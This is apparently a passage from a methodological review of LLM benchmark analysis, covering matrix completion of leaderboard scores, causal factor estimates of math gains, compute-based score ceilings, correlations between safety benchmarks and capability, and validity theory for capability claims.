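Running every benchmark on every model is expensive, so evaluators may want to estimate some scores from others. Jin and colleagues hid known scores of the models built on Qwen2.5-14B and tried to recover them by matrix completion, which fills in a table so that it matches the visible scores and needs as few underlying factors as possible. They used either the Qwen2.5-14B domain alone (the local version) or the whole leaderboard (the global version).

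They first hid 80% of the scores at random, which left an average of just over one per model. Over 1,000 repetitions, the local version was clearly more accurate. In another test, they kept three benchmarks visible for every model and hid the other three for half the models. With IFEval, BBH and GPQA visible, the root-mean-square error was 7.0 points for the local version and 12.4 for the global one.

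There are 20 ways to choose the three visible benchmarks, and the results depend mostly on whether they include IFEval and MATH Lvl 5:

| Visible among the three | Choices | Local error | Global error |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval and MATH Lvl 5 | 4 | 4.2 to 5.8 | 4.2 to 5.8 |
| IFEval only | 6 | 6.4 to 7.8 | 11.5 to 12.6 |
| MATH Lvl 5 only | 6 | 11.5 to 13.2 | 15.9 to 17.9 |
| Neither | 4 | 13.9 to 14.6 | 19.8 to 20.8 |

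When both are visible, the local version has little or no advantage. With IFEval, MATH Lvl 5 and MMLU-Pro visible, it was slightly worse, at 4.26 against 4.17, although the paper describes it as never worse.

The invented example of eight models from two base models shows how pooling can mislead. Within each base model, IFEval scores did not predict MATH scores, but the pooled slope was 0.9. An analyst using that slope would predict MATH scores of 24 and 31 for Qwen models that score 32 and 40 on IFEval, but the best prediction for both is the Qwen average MATH score, 29.

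This is a real but narrow success for grouping by base model, and it doesn't involve HCA or a causal order. The gain may also come partly from knowing the average scores in the Qwen2.5-14B domain, rather than from the relations between its benchmarks. Jin and colleagues don't report the error from always guessing the average, or from subtracting each domain's average before pooling. Either comparison would help separate these two sources, and repeating the test on other base models would show whether the advantage is general.

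### Splitting a gain in mathematics

Jin and colleagues warn evaluators that a gain on MATH may come partly from better instruction following. Their published weights allow one to calculate how much, though they don't do this themselves. Suppose fine-tuning raises IFEval by f points and MATH Lvl 5 by m points, and leaves the other four benchmarks unchanged. The second factor, z₂, then rises by 0.93f + 0.77m, and the arrow from z₂ to z₃ has weight w, so

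part through z₂ = w(0.93f + 0.77m)
remainder = m − w(0.93f + 0.77m).

This leaves out z₁, which barely changes in such a case. The weight w is 0.27 for Llama-3-8B and 0.59 for Qwen2.5-7B. The last two rows of the table use the average gains of the leaderboard's instruction-tuned models and omit those models' smaller changes on other benchmarks.

| Case | Base model | IFEval gain | MATH gain | Through z₂ | Remainder |
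|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores rise (invented) | Llama-3-8B | 10 | 10 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 10 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Only MATH rises (invented) | Llama-3-8B | 0 | 10 | 2.1 | 7.9 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 10 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Instruction-tuned models | Llama-3-8B | 41 | 6 | 11.5 | −5.5 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 10 | 19.9 | −9.9 |

In the first case, about half of the Llama model's improvement counts as mathematical and none of the Qwen model's does, even though the pair of gains is the same for both base models.

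The other rows are harder to believe. When IFEval doesn't change, the formula still attributes 4.5 of the Qwen model's 10 points to instruction following. This is because a rise in z₃ alone lowers IFEval in the fitted model, so an unchanged IFEval score implies that z₂ also rose. For the real instruction-tuned models, the formula implies that tuning damaged their mathematical ability but improved instruction following enough to more than make up for it. A simpler explanation is that w is too high, which would also fit the small MATH gains in the fine-tuning experiment.

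The split is valid for a single model only if every assumption behind the graph holds for that model. The model must descend from one of the four base models, and its scores must depend on the factors in the same way as the other descendants' scores do. The weight w must describe the effect of one skill on another, rather than developers' tendency to train both together, and it must stay the same regardless of the size of the gain. Any noise in the two scores carries over into the split because the equations have no error term. The factor z₂ must represent instruction following rather than free-text answering in general.

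An evaluator who mainly suspects that formatting explains a gain in scores doesn't need a causal model. They can mark each answer twice, once strictly and once for content only, as proposed for the training experiments. If the strict score rises by 10 points and the content score by 7, formatting accounts for 3. This method works for any model whose answers are available, but it wouldn't show whether a model solves more problems because it understands the questions better.

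### Reporting effects and choosing benchmarks

Jin and colleagues advise anyone testing a fine-tuning method to name the exact base model and estimate the method's average effect on that model, which is the conditional average treatment effect here. Their own results show how an average across base models can mislead. Training on IFEval prompts raised MATH Lvl 5 scores by an average of 1.75 points across four base models, but that average describes none of the four well.

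Fine-tuning tests by other groups support this advice. But leaderboard data are poorly suited to estimating such effects, because developers may choose different training for different base models. A fair comparison requires training each base model in the same way, preferably several times.

The advice on choosing benchmarks is more speculative. Jin and colleagues argue that specialised abilities depend on general ones, so evaluators can prioritise designing tests of general capabilities, such as BBH and MMLU-Pro. They say improvements on these tests are more substantive and less likely to come from narrow adaptation to one kind of task. This argument relies on the first arrow in the causal chain, which nobody has tested by intervention.

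The matrix completion results suggest a different choice of benchmarks for someone who wants to know all the scores. For descendants of Qwen2.5-14B, the most useful pair to run is IFEval and MATH Lvl 5, because the other benchmarks predict them badly. Adding BBH or MMLU-Pro gives the lowest errors. The errors are in raw points, so benchmarks with a wide spread of scores count for more. A benchmark can be valuable because it measures something fundamental or because it adds information the others lack, and these two criteria can favour different benchmarks.

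### Planning from pretraining compute

A developer who is deciding how much to spend on pretraining wants to know what scores the finished model could reach. The prescriptive scaling study by Zhang and colleagues addresses this question with about 5,000 existing leaderboard results and the roughly 2,400 models that they scored themselves and released as Proteus-2k. The ceiling q that they fit for each benchmark, which only the top 2% of fine-tuned models exceed, is this function of pretraining compute C:

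q(C) = y₀ + L / (1 + exp(−(a + β log₁₀ C))).

Here y₀ is the floor of an S-shaped curve, L its height, a its position, and β its steepness. The fitting penalty is about 0.98 for a model one point above the curve and about 0.02 for a model one point below it. The two penalties balance when 2% of the models are above the curve, because 2% × 0.98 = 98% × 0.02.

Zhang and colleagues prefer this ceiling to the best score because a single model's score can be misleading. One descendant of Llama-3.2-1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BBH, while the next best descendant scored 36%. They don't say what caused this, but they mention overfitting to the benchmark and leaked questions as possible reasons for such isolated high scores.

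Across the six benchmarks, the proportion of newer models under the ceiling differed from its target by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a constant ceiling that ignored compute. Accounting for compute therefore improves the predictions, though less than the smooth curves might suggest. Four of the six ceilings were stable over time, but the one for mathematics was not. A second model in the same study, based on parameter count and release date, shows how much such instability can matter.

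| Benchmark | Ceiling at 10²⁴ operations | Ceiling for 13 billion parameters, earliest date | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Lvl 5 | 54% | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro | 56% | 15% | 52% |

Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ operations. On MMLU-Pro, the compute-based ceiling and the latest size-based ceiling are nearly equal. On MATH Lvl 5, a developer who planned for 54% would have set a target 40 points too low.

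This method needs no causal graph because it estimates the highest scores reached at a given level of compute, whichever capabilities produce them. HCA estimates how changing one capability would affect another. A ceiling of 54% is the same whether instruction following helps mathematics or the reverse, so a developer deciding which of them to train needs the causal estimate.

Using the curve to plan still assumes a causal role for compute. Teams with large budgets may also have better data and more experienced staff, so a team that buys more compute without those advantages could fall short of the curve. Zhang and colleagues say that they don't assume compute is the only driver, and that their ceilings describe the training practices of the models they observed.

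They also applied the method to the principal components of the scores. Only the first component's ceiling rose clearly with compute, while the ceilings for the second and third were almost flat. This agrees with Jin and colleagues' advice to rely on pretraining for general capability and on later training for instruction following. But principal components are not HCA's factors, and the result does not show whether one factor influences another.

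The study also uses an algorithm to reduce the amount of evaluation needed. The algorithm picks the models whose scores should most reduce uncertainty in the curve relative to their size, and spreads its choices across small and large amounts of compute. With about 20% of the full evaluation budget, it recovered nearly the same ceilings as evaluating all the models. For GPQA and MUSR, 5% was enough.

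### Safety benchmarks and general capability

Some benchmarks are supposed to measure whether a model is safe, honest or well aligned with what people want. If a more capable model automatically scores higher on them, a developer could present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. To test for this, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, scored 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks. They used each model's score on the first principal component, which accounted for 70.8% of the variance, as its capability score, and computed the rank correlation between this score and the results on each safety benchmark.

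Two common tests of alignment with human preferences correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 conversational questions, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, in which users vote between two anonymous models. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. Ren and colleagues conclude that these alignment tests largely measure capability. They add that a low correlation doesn't make a safety benchmark good.

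With only 26 models, a correlation of 0.62 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.8, which extends below the 0.4 that Ren and colleagues treat as low. They also pool models from different base models and developers, so the correlation may arise because answering well requires capability, or because the developers with the most compute also do the most safety training. In the second case, the benchmark could measure safety well and still correlate with capability.

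Grouping the models helps separate these explanations, as it did for instruction following and mathematics. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, compared models from the same organisation. The correlations with capability varied in sign and averaged −0.14 for a measure of misalignment and +0.26 for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards. After adjustment for capability, models from different organisations still differed substantially in safety. The pooled correlation for jailbreaks was 0.08 in a panel of 21 models and 0.34 in an expanded panel of 41, so this correlation also depends on which models the panel includes.

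Tests that share a safety label may not measure the same thing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks to see whether those labelled with the same concept rank models similarly. Capability benchmarks did so consistently, but safety benchmarks did not. A single factor can therefore summarise several capability tests, but a single "safety factor" would hide the disagreement among safety tests.

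Greater capability could make a model safer by helping it recognise harmful requests, but also more dangerous by increasing the damage if it complies. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that a weak model is less dangerous because it can't help design a weapon even if it tries. A causal model would need separate variables for the two effects. In principle, an analyst could add safety tests to HCA's six benchmarks and see which source variables affect the test scores within each base model, but this would require safety scores for hundreds of fine-tuned models.

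### Closed models and newer reasoning models

All of HCA's results come from openly available models. The algorithm needs at least three base models for three factors, and each of the four used in the main analysis had over 150 descendants. For most closed models, outsiders can test only a few finished versions and don't know for certain which of them share a base model, so they can't control for it.

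Prescriptive scaling needs less information. Zhang and colleagues fitted a ceiling on scores for GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, using closed models whose pretraining compute was known or estimated. An S-shaped curve for the ceiling did about as well as a more flexible one. But in other public data on frontier models, they saw no gain from compute on MATH Lvl 5 or on mock competition problems.

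A company could run HCA on its own models. It may have many fine-tuned versions of several base models, and it knows what data went into each, so it could separate the effects of training on instructions from those of training on mathematics. That would remove the most serious confounder in the leaderboard analysis. It could also run an experiment by choosing some of the training runs at random.

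Newer open models raise other difficulties. Of the Proteus-2k base models that Zhang and colleagues list and that are too recent for the leaderboard, Qwen3-4B-Base has the most descendants, with 90, which may be too few for a reliable ICA. If models with 13 billion parameters can reach 94% on MATH Lvl 5, the best models' scores have little room to differ, and a straight line poorly describes how those scores depend on ability.

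Many reasoning models can spend more or less time thinking before they answer, and more time often raises their scores in mathematics. An analyst would therefore have to fix the amount of thinking for every model or include it as another cause of the scores. The base model also explains less about a reasoning model if the developer used a large share of the training computation after pretraining. Two descendants of one base model could then differ as much as two separately pretrained models.

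### What evidence a capability claim needs

Psychologists and educational researchers have long had to justify conclusions from test scores, and they call the study of such justifications validity theory. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt it to machine learning. In the version they use, validity belongs to a particular conclusion and not to the benchmark itself, so the same score can support one claim and fail to support another. They write this as

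M ∧ A → I,

which means that measurements M, together with assumptions A, imply the inference I. A researcher states the inference, lists the assumptions it needs, collects evidence for and against each one, and narrows the claim to whatever the evidence supports.

Someone might claim that a fine-tuned model has become better at mathematical reasoning because it follows instructions better, and that a developer should therefore train instruction following first. This claim combines several inferences, one of them causal. Freiesleben and Zezulka do not include causal inference among the five types they discuss, but their procedure extends to it naturally.

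| Inference | What has to be true | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| From these questions to similar ones | The model did not train on the test questions, and there are enough of them | New questions from the same source |
| From one test to others | The gain appears on other mathematics tests and under other marking rules | Several tests in different formats |
| From tests to mathematical reasoning | The tests cover the main parts of the ability, and the marking reflects it | Expert review, and marking for content alone |
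| From a gain to its cause | Better instruction following produced the gain | Training experiments with a control group |
| From the cause to a decision | The choice serves the developer's purpose without unacceptable side effects | Results on other skills and on safety |

Better evidence for one inference can't make up for a failure in another. A large, well-controlled experiment would not help if the developer had trained the model on the test questions. Factor models such as the one Kearns proposes can support the inferences in the second and third rows, because they estimate what several tests have in common. HCA is an attempt to supply evidence for the fourth without an experiment.

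Freiesleben and Zezulka use ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, to show that a narrower claim can hold when a broader one fails. When other researchers rebuilt the test set by the original procedure, models did 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. The original scores therefore overestimated how many new images a model would classify correctly, but were still a good guide to which model was better.

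Evaluators can narrow claims about language models in a similar way, so that supporting them doesn't require knowing what the latent capabilities are. The claim that this model gained 10 points on MATH Lvl 5 under strict marking requires only the first row of the table. The claim that this training recipe helps Qwen2.5-7B more than Llama-3-8B on that test requires repeated runs of the recipe on both models.
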